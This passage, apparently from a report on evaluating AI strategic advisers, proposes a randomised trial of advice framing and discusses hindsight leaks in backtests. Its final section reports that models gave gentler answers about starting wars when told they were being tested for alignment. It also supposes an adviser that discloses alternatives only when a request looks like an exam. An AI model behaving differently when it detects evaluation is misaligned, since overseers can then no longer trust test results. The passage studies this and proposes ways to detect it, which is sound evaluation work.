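A randomised trial would be needed to show that one form of advice leads to better decisions than another. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) offers a template. In its City Manager Game, participants make a forecast, can receive advice, and then make a final forecast. The researchers vary whether the advice appears to come from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. A trial of framing would instead vary the form of the advice and keep its source the same.

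Managers in teams of three could each read the same file about a proposed factory and privately divide their 100 points. The researchers would then randomly assign each team a probability forecast, an optimised plan, three scenarios, or a mixture of scenarios, probabilities and a recommendation. A fifth group of teams would get only the file. One adviser should write all four reports beforehand from the same analysis and at about the same length, because a better-researched report could be more effective regardless of its form. After reading, the managers would divide their points again, discuss the case for 90 minutes and choose. Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing people alone, the model alone and the two together, so the researchers should also record what the adviser would have chosen by itself.

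With a simulated factory, a computer can run each choice through 1,000 possible futures, which removes most of the luck from the results. The main outcome would be the average regret of the team's choice. Researchers could also record the change in the effective number of options, which options disappeared, how accurate the team's probabilities were, and whether anyone proposed something outside the report. They shouldn't judge the advice by how much the managers liked it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

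The choice of simulated futures could decide the result. If most of them contain shocks that the forecast left out, the scenarios will probably do better, and if none contain such shocks, the plan probably will. A separate group should set the mix of futures before seeing the reports, and the researchers should publish results with and without the shocks.

The trial needs about 100 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two forms. Five groups would take 500 teams, or 1,500 managers. Each team counts as one observation, because its members influence one another. The researchers should name one main comparison in advance, such as the plan against the mixture, since testing every pair would require a larger sample. They could also have each team make a practice decision first. If practice scores correlated at 0.5 with final scores,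 adjusting for them would cut the number of teams needed by a quarter.

Three months later, each team would receive news, such as a large carmaker's order for the rival's battery, and could revise its decision at a cost. This would test whether teams that had read scenarios recognise an early sign sooner, and whether teams with a plan stick to it too long.

A later study could follow real companies for five or ten years, mainly to see how they use the advice. It would be less useful for judging the advice by its results, because each real decision has only one outcome and luck can hide a lot, as the earlier figure of about 420 companies for each kind of plant shows.

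### Hindsight in tests on past decisions

Tests on past decisions avoid the long wait for outcomes, but the adviser may already know what happened. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a language model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work because models can't reliably judge when a piece of their knowledge became available. Its proposed system breaks the model's reasoning into separate claims and keeps only those it can verify were known when the decision was made.

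Even a model with no memory of the outcome can pick up clues from the test itself. Suppose a tester in 2026 asks, as if it were 2024, whether a rival will open a factory by 2030. If the test includes only questions that already have answers, the factory must have opened, because a "no" would not be certain until 2030. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using only questions whose answer would be known by the time of the test, whatever it turned out to be. It also shows that search engines leak information about later events despite date limits. One search returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

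Hindsight is especially misleading in a test of scenarios. An adviser that remembers the oil crisis can include an embargo among its scenarios for a case set in 1972 and seem to have covered the possibilities well. Hindsight may also have helped Polyscene in its test on recent wars. A tester can disguise the company, change some of the figures and see whether the actual outcome still appears among the scenarios. If it appears only in the undisguised version, the adviser was probably remembering it. Human teams need disguised cases too, because many managers have heard of Shell's scenarios.

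The safest test uses events that haven't happened yet. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 sets of related questions about events up to 2028. Developers can already check whether an adviser's answers are consistent with each other, and can check their accuracy once the outcomes are known.

### Advisers that know they are being tested

An adviser may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it, and it fell for every model.

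The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mainly because models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. Chupilkin doesn't take this as evidence of deception. A blunt announcement may also have a stronger effect than a suspicion the model forms by itself.

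An adviser might also frame the future differently when it is being tested, listing three alternatives when a prompt looks like an exam but giving a busy executive only one. Multiple-choice questions about nuclear war are easy to recognise as tests, so good results on them may not carry over to ordinary board papers.

A company can reduce the problem by building tests from its own work. The battery maker could take an old request to the adviser, with its original attachments and untidy wording, change one important fact, and submit it through the usual account. It could then resubmit the same request with a note labelling it a test of balanced advice. If only the answer to the labelled request includes the strongest rejected option, the adviser can disclose alternatives but doesn't do so reliably. Matching answers would be less conclusive because the adviser might have recognised both requests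 as tests, so the company should also score a random sample of the reports its directors have already used.
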